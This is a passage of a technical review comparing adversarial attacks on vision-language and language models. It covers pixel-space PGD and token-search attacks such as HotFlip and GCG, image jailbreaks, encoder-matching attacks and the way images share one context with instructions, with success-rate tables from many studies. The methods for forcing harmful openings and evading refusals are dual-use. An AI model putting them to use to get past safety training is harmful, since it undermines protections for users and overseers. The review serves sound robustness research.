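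Learned features may not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a new network couldn't learn a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples *adversarial bugs*, blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist even in various networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing from data, so learned features can't be the only cause of adversarial examples in general. Another possible cause is that networks store more features than they have units, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that this is enough to make a network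 vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently matches to a concept. They sampled this set by starting from random static and following the gradient until the match was strong. For CLIP, the samples for one concept varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A set that fills so much of the space comes close to every picture. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust.

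But a string of random letters gave about the same number of dimensions as a real description. The samples also began as static, which already varies in every dimension. The high number may therefore be partly another way of stating the fact it is supposed to explain, that a small change is enough from almost any starting point.

Checking whether networks lose accuracy as they become more robust can help tell the explanations apart. If networks are fragile only because their gradients are needlessly large, it should be possible to make them robust without losing accuracy. If they are fragile because they use helpful but non-robust features, removing those features should make them less accurate. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the effect of picture size with almost no loss of accuracy until the effect had nearly disappeared, and then accuracy began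 to fall. This suggests that both explanations are partly right.

Repeating the relabelling experiment at several resolutions would be a more direct test. If larger pictures are more vulnerable because they contain more non-robust features, a new network should learn more from the small changes at high resolution, but it should not if the cause is larger gradients.

### Why text has no close equivalent

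The smallest possible change to a text is to add, remove or replace one character. The reader can usually see the change, and it often alters the meaning. For example, changing one letter turns "the payment is now due" into "the payment is not due". A writer can only swap whole tokens, so they can't slightly adjust the numbers that represent the text inside the model, even though there are many of them. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, 32 tokens become 131,072, almost as many as the colour values in the picture above.

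Some changes to text can also be invisible. The Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart look the same in most fonts, but computers store them as different characters, and a tokenizer usually turns them into different tokens. Other characters take up no visible space. But these changes give an attacker few options. If each of the roughly 160 letters in a 32-word text had one look-alike, the attacker would have 160 bits to work with, compared with about 239,000 in the picture at a budget of 1/255. Software can also convert look-alikes back and delete invisible characters without harming ordinary English text. Pixels have no equally clean fix, because a camera could have recorded any of the altered values.

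Synonyms are a different kind of exception, since readers can see them but may not object. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, replaced about 10% of the words in each text with words of similar meaning, searching for the replacements that did the most damage. This reduced the accuracy of a network that judged whether Yelp reviews were positive from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random changes had almost no effect. Human raters classified the altered texts about as well as the originals and gave them similar scores for writing quality. The wording can still be odd. In one spam message, "loan request" became "borrower petition", though a reader might accept this as clumsy English.

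Kuleshov and colleagues attribute this weakness to *spurious token correlations*. In a limited set of examples, some words from a large vocabulary will appear mostly in one class by chance, and the network learns to rely on them. This cause applies only to inputs made of separate symbols, and it should matter less for models trained on far more text. The networks in the study are also much older than current language models, so its numbers may not apply today.

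The study also distinguishes between replacing words with synonyms and adding an irrelevant passage to a text. Synonym attacks exploit a model's sensitivity to differences that don't affect the meaning, while an added passage distracts the model. Only synonym attacks resemble an invisible change to a picture, but they still visibly change the words.

### Small changes in vision-language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers. In September 2026, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar tested how small a change to an image can be and still make a vision-language model report a different subject (*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*). Earlier attacks of this kind typically let each color value change by up to 8/255 or 16/255 of its range. Changes within a fixed limit can still be visible, since noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass, so smaller limits are a better test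 of changes that people can't notice.

Zhang and colleagues used 469 pairs of everyday photographs from 102 categories. Each pair had a source picture and a target picture with a different subject. With white-box access, they altered the source so that each of its visual embeddings became similar to the embedding at the same position in the target. For Qwen3-VL, their main model, they also matched the image features that enter the early layers of the language model.

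They then asked the model, in separate conversations, what the main object was, whether the target was present and whether the source was present. An attack counted as a *complete replacement* only if the model named the target, confirmed that it was there and denied that the source was there. They repeated the test on an older model, Qwen2.5-VL:

| Budget | Qwen3-VL, confirms target | Qwen3-VL, complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL, confirms target | Qwen2.5-VL, complete replacement |
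|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

A perturbation limit of 4/255 was enough to make both models confirm an absent object in about four out of five cases. Removing the original subject was harder. An attack that optimised the picture for the target's name fully replaced the subject in only about 24% of cases, even at 16/255, because the model often still reported the original subject too. A third attack, which compared the encoder's output as a whole instead of position by position, made the model deny the original subject more often but almost never made it name the target.

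Videos needed even smaller changes. At 1/255, replacement was complete in 35.9% of 128 video pairs and almost none of the image pairs. The videos and photographs came from different collections, which may explain part of the difference. The number of frames doesn't seem to explain it, because the success rate at 2/255 changed by less than 8 percentage points when Zhang and colleagues varied the sampling rate from one frame every two seconds to four frames per second. More frames gave the attacker more values to change, but also more of the original scene to overwrite.

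These figures show what is possible under ideal conditions for an attacker. The altered pictures didn't have to survive compression or resizing, or work on a second model. On LLaVA-1.5, the optimisation didn't converge within the allowed number of steps, so the results may not hold beyond the two Qwen models. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged all the answers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't check its judgements against human ones.

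Even an incomplete replacement can be misleading, because the model tends to combine the two scenes into one believable description. In one case, Zhang and colleagues altered a film scene to resemble a video of someone peeling a potato. The model described a person in the film's outdoor setting peeling an object with a knife. Asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which appeared in neither video.

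## Why is it easier to search over pixels than over words, and how large is the measured advantage?

An attacker with white-box access can follow the gradient across pixels in small steps. With words, the attacker can only use the gradient to pick possible replacements, and then has to test them. Early experiments found a large advantage for images, but they used weak text attacks, and better ones have since narrowed the gap.

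### What both searches optimise

Carlini and colleagues chose a short harmful opening and optimised the input to make the model likely to begin with it. They found that a model that begins this way goes on to write harmful text without further help. They used a fixed opening because a gradient can't directly optimise for harmfulness in general. Many different answers would count as harmful, and checking for all of them would mean letting the model write a long answer and then tracing the gradient back through every word.

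Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, write the score as a loss, a number that the attacker wants to reduce:

ℓ = −[log p(y₁ | image, text) + log p(y₂ | image, text, y₁) + …]

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the chosen opening. The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin with that opening and about 0.7 if the probability that it does is one half. The attacker supplies the earlier tokens of the opening instead of having the model generate them, and so can compute the whole sum in one run of the model.

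### One step over pixels

The standard method for images is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017. If δ is the change made to the picture so far, one step is

δ_new = clip(δ − α · sign(∂ℓ/∂δ), −ε, ε)

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value and moves each value by a small amount α in the direction that lowers the loss. The clip function then reduces any change larger than the budget ε to ε, which is the "projection" in projected gradient descent (PGD). The one-line method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* took a single step of size ε. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can change direction when the gradient changes.

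Take a toy loss that depends on only two numbers:

L(u, v) = (u − 2)² + 4(v − 1)²

Both numbers start at 0, where the loss is 8. The gradient there is (−4, −8), so the loss falls at a rate of 4 as u rises and 8 as v rises. If u and v are pixel values and α is 0.1, the first step raises both to 0.1. The gradient predicts a loss of 8 − 0.4 − 0.8 = 6.8, which is close to the actual loss of 6.85 because the step is small. With a budget of 0.3, the third step brings the loss to 4.85, and the clip function then keeps both values at 0.3, so the loss stops falling. Without a budget, twenty steps reach u = 2 and v = 1, where the loss is zero.

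A real model's loss is far more complicated, but the search can behave similarly. When Lin and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5, the loss fell from 0.492 after 100 steps to 0.075 after 300 and 0.007 after 900. By their formula, the probability that the model would begin with the chosen opening rose from 61% to 93% and then more than 99%.

### One step over words

Now suppose u and v are the two numbers in a token's embedding. The attacker can't move to (0.1, 0.1) unless some token has that embedding.

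HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2017, uses the gradient to guess which replacement would help most:

predicted change in loss = (e_new − e_old) · ∇ℓ

The attacker takes the difference between the two embeddings, multiplies each number in it by the corresponding slope, and adds the products. This is the same prediction that worked well for the pixel step. Suppose the vocabulary of the toy model has four other tokens:

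| Token | Embedding (u, v) | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | (0, 0) | 8 | 8 |
| A | (6, 0) | −16 | 20 |
| B | (2, 0.5) | −4 | 1 |
| C | (1, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| D | (−1, 1) | 4 | 9 |

This loss cannot be negative, so the predictions for A and B are impossible. The slope at the starting point gives little information about the loss that far away. An attacker who relied on the ranking would choose A and raise the loss from 8 to 20, but trying both would show that B lowers it to 1.

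Token A ranks first mainly because its embedding is far from the current one. It changes only u, although the loss falls twice as fast with v. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies this as a general flaw, because the ranking doesn't separate a token's distance from how well its direction fits the gradient. The paper proposes considering direction first, which would rank B first in this example.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known text attack, which builds on the same idea. The attack, *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and improves the string one replacement at a time. As *Mask-GCG* (2025) describes it, each iteration computes the gradient, samples from the promising replacements, runs the model to get the loss of each candidate, and updates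 the string. "Greedy" refers to taking the best candidate at each step, and a "coordinate" is one position in the string.

A PGD step on an image takes far less computation than a GCG step on text. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and it adjusts all 150,528 colour values of a small image. A GCG step needs the same two passes plus a forward pass for every candidate token swap, and it changes only one token. It may not find an improvement, because the candidates the gradient ranks highest may all be bad.

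### Failed text attacks and successful image attacks

Carlini and colleagues tested two text attacks that were among the strongest at the time, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA replaces tokens position by position. GBDA optimises a probability for each possible token and then samples a text from those probabilities. The attacker could add 30 tokens to a harmless conversation and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

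Earlier researchers had often let the attacker control the text immediately before the model's output. In a chatbot, though, the software inserts a marker between the user's message and the answer, and the user can't change it. Carlini and colleagues kept this restriction and placed the added tokens either before the user's question ("distant") or after it ("nearby"):

| Model | Safety training | ARCA, distant | ARCA, nearby | GBDA, distant | GBDA, nearby |
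|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | No | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The gap between 61% and 8% for nearby tokens suggests that safety training helped protect Vicuna. But the distant attack also failed on LLaMA, which had no safety training, so some of the failures must have another cause.

To test whether the attacks were too weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They put many different token sequences in front of a piece of Wikipedia text and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. For example, the model nearly always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but if the preceding text opens a bracket before the name, it may close the bracket instead. They chose outputs that appeared for about one sequence in a million, and the attack had to find any sequence that produced the chosen output.

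| Tokens the attack could use | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force had already found a solution to every test, but the better of the two attacks failed nearly nine in ten. With ten times as many tokens to work with, it still failed more than two thirds.

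The solutions were rare but not unique. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens. If one in a million works, there are about 2,500 solutions, and far more for longer sequences. However, each test required one specific and unlikely output, while a jailbreak can succeed with many different answers. The 11.1% therefore shows that the search misses solutions, but it doesn't measure how often the search would miss a jailbreak.

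The tests show that a failed search for a weakness is poor evidence that none exists, though they don't prove that Vicuna had such a weakness for a text attack to find. Carlini and colleagues therefore rejected the reassuring interpretation of their own results.

Their image attacks, which used PGD with white-box access, succeeded every time on LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter. Each attack started from random noise and tried to make the model produce phrases from the same collection of toxic texts. The image and text attacks are fairly comparable because MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA both use Vicuna as their language model, and an image in MiniGPT-4 takes up 32 positions in the prompt, close to the text attack's 30 tokens.

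| Model | Attack success rate | Mean size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| MiniGPT-4, second version (with human feedback) | 100% | 2.71 |
| MiniGPT-4, first version (instruction tuning) | 100% | 2.51 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On average, the other models needed changes 2.9 to 4.5 times as large as LLaVA did, a considerable difference between systems with similar designs. These means don't support the claim in the original table's caption and the paper's conclusion that LLaVA is ten times more vulnerable than the others.

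If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such experiments, a distance of 0.86 corresponds to a typical change of just over half a step of 1/255. A change this small may not survive saving the picture as a file, which rounds every value to a whole step. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, found that rounding could break an attack. They fixed this by adding a little random noise during the search, so that the finished image would tolerate small errors. Pixels are therefore discrete too, but rounding moves a value by at most half a step, while replacing an arbitrary embedding with the nearest word can move it much further.

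### The same objective with images and with words

Qi and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison on MiniGPT-4. They optimised an image and a text, each taking up 32 positions in the prompt, to make the same 66 hateful sentences as likely as possible. For the text they used AutoPrompt, a 2020 improvement on HotFlip, and didn't require the result to look natural. Both searches ran for 5,000 rounds, but the text search took about 12 times as much computation.

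They then combined each result with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers per instruction and checked by hand whether the model had complied. The reported percentages fit 13 instructions for identity attacks, 9 for disinformation, 15 for violence and crime, and 3 for hostility towards humanity as a whole, which add up to 40. The last column of this table weights the categories accordingly:

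| Input | Identity attack | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Attack image, budget 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| Attack image, budget 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| Attack image, budget 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% | 78.8% |
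| Attack image, no budget | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 82.3% |
| Attack text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% |

Overall, the text raised compliance by about 6 percentage points, while the images raised it by 27 to 43. The results varied by category, and the text did better than the most restricted image on disinformation and nearly as well on identity attacks. Most of the text's overall shortfall comes from violence and crime, where it halved the model's compliance compared with no attack. The last category has only about 30 answers per row, so its differences mean little. The model was also easy to misuse without an attack, complying with about 40% of the requests when shown an ordinary picture.

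Qi and colleagues also paired the attacks with 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. One automatic classifier flagged 34.8% of the outputs with an ordinary image, 54.8% with the attack text (32 optimised words), 53.6% with the most restricted attack image (a budget of 16/255) and 67.2% with the best attack image. On this test, the attack text was about as effective as the most restricted image.

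The restricted image had nevertheless reached a lower loss than the text. Even among images, a looser limit on pixel changes didn't always cause more harm. A limit of 32/255 worked better than no limit for violence and for hostility to humanity. The loss measures how likely the model is to write 66 particular sentences, which is only loosely related to whether it will help with an unrelated crime. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that pixels are easier to optimise than to the claim that images make better jailbreaks.

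Qi and colleagues cautioned that no theorem guarantees an advantage for images and that better methods for searching over words might narrow the gap. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) later compared the two on Meta's Chameleon and found that images again beat text optimised for the same objective, with a third of the computation.

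### Better text attacks

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that an improved text attack might make safety-trained language models produce harmful output. Their reasons were that image attacks had already shown that harmful embeddings exist and that current text attacks missed solutions known to exist. The first reason is weaker because an image can produce embeddings that match no words, so a successful image doesn't imply that a successful text exists.

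Evidence for the conjecture came almost at once. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues used GCG to optimise a single suffix for many harmful requests on two sizes of Vicuna, the model family that the earlier attacks had barely affected. Its success showed that Vicuna had seemed resistant at least partly because the earlier searches were weak. The suffix also produced forbidden content from ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights were not public.

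It is harder to say how much better GCG was, because the criteria for success differ. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows the method of Zou and colleagues, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so an evasive or meaningless answer can pass. Carlini and colleagues required a specific toxic word, which is stricter in one way, but they still counted an answer in which Vicuna swore at the user and then explained that it was joking.

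Researchers have since improved almost every part of GCG. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists methods that choose better target phrases and starting points, replace several tokens at once, train a second model to generate suffixes, or look for the best place in the prompt to insert the suffix. Others reduce the computation each step needs, for instance by screening candidates with a smaller model before the large one evaluates them.

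Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, go further and drop the fixed opening. They argue that demanding one exact phrase makes the search unnecessarily hard, because many other phrases would express the same willingness to help. Their method accepts any answer with the intended meaning and builds the attack text piece by piece while keeping it fluent. They report an average success rate of 99.71% on 26 open models, measured by their own criterion and on language models rather than a matched set of vision-language models. Still, if text can succeed almost every time on open models, images can't have a much higher success rate there, though they could take less computation to optimise.

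Text attacks also work on models that accept images. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on 16 adapter-based models without giving them any images. They optimised each suffix on two models and tested it on all 16. The highest success rates were 100% on both the two optimised models and the other 14, although a single suffix's success rate could range from 0% to 100% between models. Protecting only the image input therefore can't make such a model safe.

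Searching without the constraint of a vocabulary makes gradient steps possible, but it doesn't guarantee that every run finds a good solution. In the same study, Gupta and colleagues also attacked text-only models by optimising 80 embeddings directly, without requiring them to match any words. They repeated each attack five times and found that the results depended surprisingly strongly on chance.

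### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies test optimised images and optimised text on the same vision-language models. Of these, Rahmatullaev and colleagues report the results most favourable to images. They used harmful requests from SafeBench, which covers 23 risk areas, and a separate model, Llama Guard, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. They optimised one image for each target model, first to make the model begin its answer with a single agreeable phrase and then with any of several. The text attack was a GCG suffix intended to work on many models.

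| Model | No attack | GCG suffix | Image, one opening | Image, several openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 26.6% | 20.5% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.9% | 23.7% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4% | 40.1% | 48.3% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5% | 33.2% | 43.2% | 87.3% |

The attack in the final column beats the suffix by 33 to 67 percentage points, but much of that gap comes from the change of target. GCG normally aims for a fixed opening, so the image with one opening is the fairer comparison. That image beats the suffix by 8 to 25 points on three models and trails it by 6 on Phi. Even these figures may overstate the advantage of images, because each image was made for the model it attacked and the suffix was not.

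Rahmatullaev and colleagues also tested a much simpler attack, in which they started the model's answer with an agreeable phrase and let the model continue. This produced unsafe answers in 40.1% of cases on Phi and 45.3% on LLaVA, more than the image with one opening did on either model. The attack requires control over the beginning of the answer, which someone running an open model has but an ordinary chatbot user usually doesn't.

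Lin and colleagues obtained a more mixed result with 100 harmful instructions. They optimised images on LLaVA-1.5 and text suffixes on Mistral-7B, then tried them on five other vision-language models. The image attack had up to 100 different pictures per instruction and counted as successful if any of them worked. In a separate test it had only one:

| Target model | GCG suffix | Image, up to 100 tries | Image, one try |
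|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 74% | 61% | 26% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | 53% | 84% | 53% |
| Idefics3 (Llama 3) | 34% | 53% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5% | 5% | 1% |

Averaged over the five models, the suffixes succeeded in 36% of cases, and the images in 41% with up to 100 tries and 23% with one. Lin and colleagues don't report how many suffixes they tried per instruction, so it isn't clear which image result to compare them with. Their improved image attack did somewhat better than standard PGD, averaging 48%, but it still succeeded less often than the text suffixes on LLaVA-1.6 and Llama-3.2-Vision.

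The choice of source models also matters. The text suffix worked best on the version of LLaVA that contains a Mistral model, like the one used to optimise the suffix. The images worked best on InstructBLIP, which contains Vicuna, as does LLaVA-1.5, the source model for the images. Each attack may have worked best where its source and target were most alike. The results are better evidence of how well particular attacks transfer between models than of which input is easier to search with full access.

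Other recent work is less directly comparable. *PolyJailbreak* (2025) found that text-only attacks generally beat attacks with images on Llama models and commercial systems, but the image attacks it names, such as FigStep, use pictures of text or pictures chosen for their content. The result therefore doesn't test gradient search over pixels. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) combined altered images with altered text to make models misdescribe pictures. On LLaVA, the overall score was 0.693 without the text component and 0.681 without the image component, so neither component was clearly more important.

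The advantage of pixels may also depend on how a model generates text. *GPO-V* (2026) describes pixel values as relatively easy to optimise, but reports that aiming for a fixed opening to the answer works only moderately well on diffusion language models. These models fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right, so forcing the first few words may have less influence on the rest.

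No single figure describes the current advantage. The strongest evidence is that image attacks take less computation to optimise, by a factor of 12 on MiniGPT-4 and 3 on Chameleon, but both results come from older models and neither comparison used the latest text attacks. The evidence on success rates is inconsistent. Image attacks had success rates 22 to 37 points higher in the 2023 test with 40 instructions, while recent comparisons range from a clear lead for images to a clear lead for text. A better test would give both attacks white-box access to the same current models, with the same target, computation, number of tries and judge.

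The results on Phi also show why Carlini and colleagues' warning about failed text attacks applies to images. The image attack reached 20.5% with one target opening and 93.4% with several. A researcher who tried only one opening might have concluded that Phi was fairly resistant.

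## What weaknesses come from joining an image encoder to a language model?

Anyone who has a network's weights can run a gradient search over its inputs. Adapter-based models have further weaknesses because of how developers join the image encoder to the language model. The projector can give the language model embeddings that match no word. The encoder is often a public network that an attacker can download. The language model also processes the picture in the same sequence as its instructions, and nothing in the architecture marks the picture as data rather than instructions.

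### Images as soft prompts

Before most language models accepted images, researchers knew that freely chosen embeddings could steer a model's behavior. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few vectors in front of a text and used gradients to adjust them until the model did a task well. They kept the model *frozen*, meaning its weights didn't change. The tuned vectors are called a *soft prompt*, as opposed to a *hard prompt* made of real words.

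"The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning" tested Google's T5 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. For the largest model, tuning a soft prompt (a sequence of learned input vectors) worked as well as retraining all 11 billion weights. The standard prompt had 100 vectors, but going beyond 20 brought only small gains, and the largest model did well with just one. An image in MiniGPT-4 takes up 32 positions, so it is long enough to act as such a prompt.

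The best soft prompt is at least as good as the best hard prompt of the same length, because its free vectors can be set equal to word embeddings. On this basis, *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks word prompts as the least powerful method, free input embeddings as more powerful, and a full prefix, which also sets the values at the prompt's positions in later layers, as the most powerful. An image in a simple adapter-based model corresponds to free input embeddings. Qwen3-VL also adds image features to the first three layers of its language model, which is a step towards a full prefix. An attacker still has to produce those features through the encoder.

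Good word prompts are also hard to find in principle. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that finding the best word prompt of limited length for a given model and task is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. They also proved that, for some sets of questions, no model with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers through such prompts, but earlier work they cite found that a soft prompt can make a suitable model memorise any finite set of examples. The hardness proof concerns the worst case and uses specially constructed models. Real attacks can be much easier, as the success of GCG shows. The proof also doesn't show that good soft prompts are easy to find.

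Soft prompts have limits too. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) describe a trained model as a predictor that starts with expectations formed in training and uses the prompt as evidence about its current task. They argue that no prompt is enough for some tasks, which require changes to the model's weights. Lester and colleagues' experiments fit this view. With versions of T5 trained only to fill gaps in text, soft prompts worked well for just two of the five model sizes, and on many tasks some models never gave a valid answer.

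These limits probably offer little protection against jailbreaks, because safety training makes harmful answers unlikely without removing the model's ability to write them. A soft prompt can also make a model produce text it hasn't memorised. In Kuratov and colleagues' experiments, one vector could make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce as much text from fan fiction posted online after the model's release as from old books.

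In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) treated an image as a soft prompt. They trained an encoder to turn each picture into two embeddings that would lead a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters to write the right caption. They described this as prefix tuning in which the prefix depends on the image. During training, the gradient from the caption passed back through the language model to the two embeddings and into the encoder. An attacker uses the same route but continues to the pixels. Developers can't easily remove this route because they need it to train the connection between the encoder and the language model.

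Training doesn't make image embeddings resemble word embeddings either. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) trained a LLaVA-style model and looked for the word closest to each image embedding. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The closest word usually scored only about 0.1 and had nothing to do with the picture. A random list of 2,048 numbers would typically score about the same with the closest of 150,000 other random lists. Since the embeddings of ordinary photographs don't match words, a defender can't detect an attack just by checking whether an image's embeddings do.

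### From soft prompts to pixels

In the prompt-tuning experiments, researchers chose the vectors directly. An attacker with an image has to find pixels that the encoder and projector turn into useful vectors. In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is possible by trying to put a whole harmful request into an image that looks like noise. They optimised the image so that some of its embeddings were close to those of the request's words. This required the encoder, the projector and the table of word embeddings, but no gradients from the rest of the language model.

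They tested five vision-language models with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. GPT-4 judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer contained relevant harmful content. They also recorded how often the model recognised the request, whether or not it complied:

| Model | Typed request, success | Image alone, request recognised | Image alone, success | Image with harmless text, success | FigStep, success |
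|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 15.6% | 42.7% | 27.5% | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 2.7% | 91.7% | 74.2% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| InternVL, 13B | 8.5% | 80.6% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 40.0% |
| InternVL, 34B | 4.3% | 86.2% | 42.7% | 60.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen-VL | 1.3% | 83.4% | 59.2% | 76.3% | 75.8% |

In four of the five models, the image conveyed the request more than 80% of the time, so the encoder does little to block this kind of soft prompt. LLaVA-1.5 turns a picture into 576 embeddings, and one of the requests takes only about 12 tokens, so most of the embeddings didn't have to match anything.

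The models also refused far less often than when they received the same request as text. An exact match would presumably have removed this difference, since the models would have received the same numbers as for the typed words. The approximate match seems to have been close enough for the models to understand the request but not close enough to trigger the usual refusal, which depends on what safety training covers.

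FigStep, in the last column, uses a picture of written text and requires no access to the model and no optimisation. It beat the optimised image alone on every model. FigStep also includes a written prompt, so it is fairer to compare it with the optimised image plus harmless text, which beat FigStep by 0.4 to 15.3 percentage points. The experiment shows that pixels can act as a soft prompt, but an attacker who only wants a jailbreak may gain little from optimising an image.

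### When the attacker has only the encoder

In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) needed even less access, using CLIP's weights but nothing from the projector or the language model. They aimed to split a forbidden request into a vague, harmless question and an ordinary-looking picture that supplies the forbidden subject. They computed a harmful picture's CLIP embedding, then altered a harmless picture until its embedding was nearly the same. This took 10 to 15 minutes on one modest graphics processor.

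The reason is clear from LLaVA's equations, where g is the image encoder and W the projector's matrix. If X is the harmful picture and X′ the altered one, then

g(X′) ≈ g(X) implies W · g(X′) ≈ W · g(X)

This holds for any matrix W, so the attacker doesn't need to know W. The language model receives only the projector's output, so it has almost no information to distinguish the two pictures.

Shayegani and colleagues tested eight kinds of forbidden content and had three volunteers judge the answers without seeing the inputs. On LLaVA, 85% to 87% of attempts succeeded, depending on whether the target picture showed an object, written words or both. On LLaMA-Adapter V2, 60% to 63% succeeded. The researchers warn that LLaMA-Adapter V2 isn't necessarily safer, because it is also worse at understanding images.

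The attack by Shayegani and colleagues succeeded less than 1% of the time when they matched an image to CLIP's embedding of a written phrase instead of a picture. CLIP puts pictures and captions in separate regions of its embedding space, and the researchers suspect that an image pushed towards the caption region resembles nothing the language model has learned to interpret. Geng and colleagues succeeded with written requests, but they matched the projector's output to the language model's own word embeddings.

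Matching the encoder's output only disguises a picture. If a model refuses to answer the question when given the harmful picture, it should also refuse when given the disguised one. The high success rates therefore depend on a second weakness, the models' tendency to answer vague questions about harmful pictures. Geng and colleagues also ran this attack on their five models, where it succeeded only 23% to 43% of the time. Their requests, models and judging criterion were different, so these figures don't contradict the earlier ones, but they suggest that the attack is less effective on a wider range of requests.

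Jain and colleagues see developers' reliance on pretrained encoders as a general problem, because a model can inherit weaknesses that attackers already know how to exploit. How much an attacker gains from this depends on whether the developer changed the encoder. LLaVA uses CLIP's encoder unchanged, so an image optimised on CLIP produces the same encoder output inside LLaVA. Someone attacking Qwen3-VL would need the version of the encoder that the Qwen team modified. The team published it with the rest of the model, but a company that keeps its weights secret wouldn't. Shayegani and colleagues present their attack as a danger to closed models that contain public encoders, but both models in their main tests were open.

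### One context for instructions and images

Traditional software can keep instructions apart from data. A program can send a database a command and a customer's name through separate channels, and the database won't execute the name even if it looks like a command. A vision-language model has no such separation. Kim and colleagues write the input to each layer of a LLaVA-style language model as a single sequence:

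x = (t_sys, v, t_usr)

The model processes the developer's instructions, the image and the user's text as one sequence. Through an operation called *attention*, each position in the sequence collects information from the positions before it. The same weights control attention for all three parts, so the architecture gives the developer's instructions no special authority. The model has to learn during training which parts to obey.

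Tsimpoukelli and colleagues showed that a language model can use image embeddings anywhere in a prompt, in any order and mixed with text, without having its weights adjusted for images. They called the transformer "modality-agnostic", meaning that it runs the same computation on every kind of input. This is useful for answering questions about several pictures, but it also lets a picture influence the model in all the ways text can.

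The difference between images and words also shrinks inside the language model. Kim and colleagues found that the words closest to image embeddings at the model's input were not meaningful, but that its output at the same positions often named what was in the picture, such as a cat's "tail" or "belly". The model had learned to translate image embeddings into something like words without being trained directly to do so. It can presumably translate a picture of an instruction in the same way.

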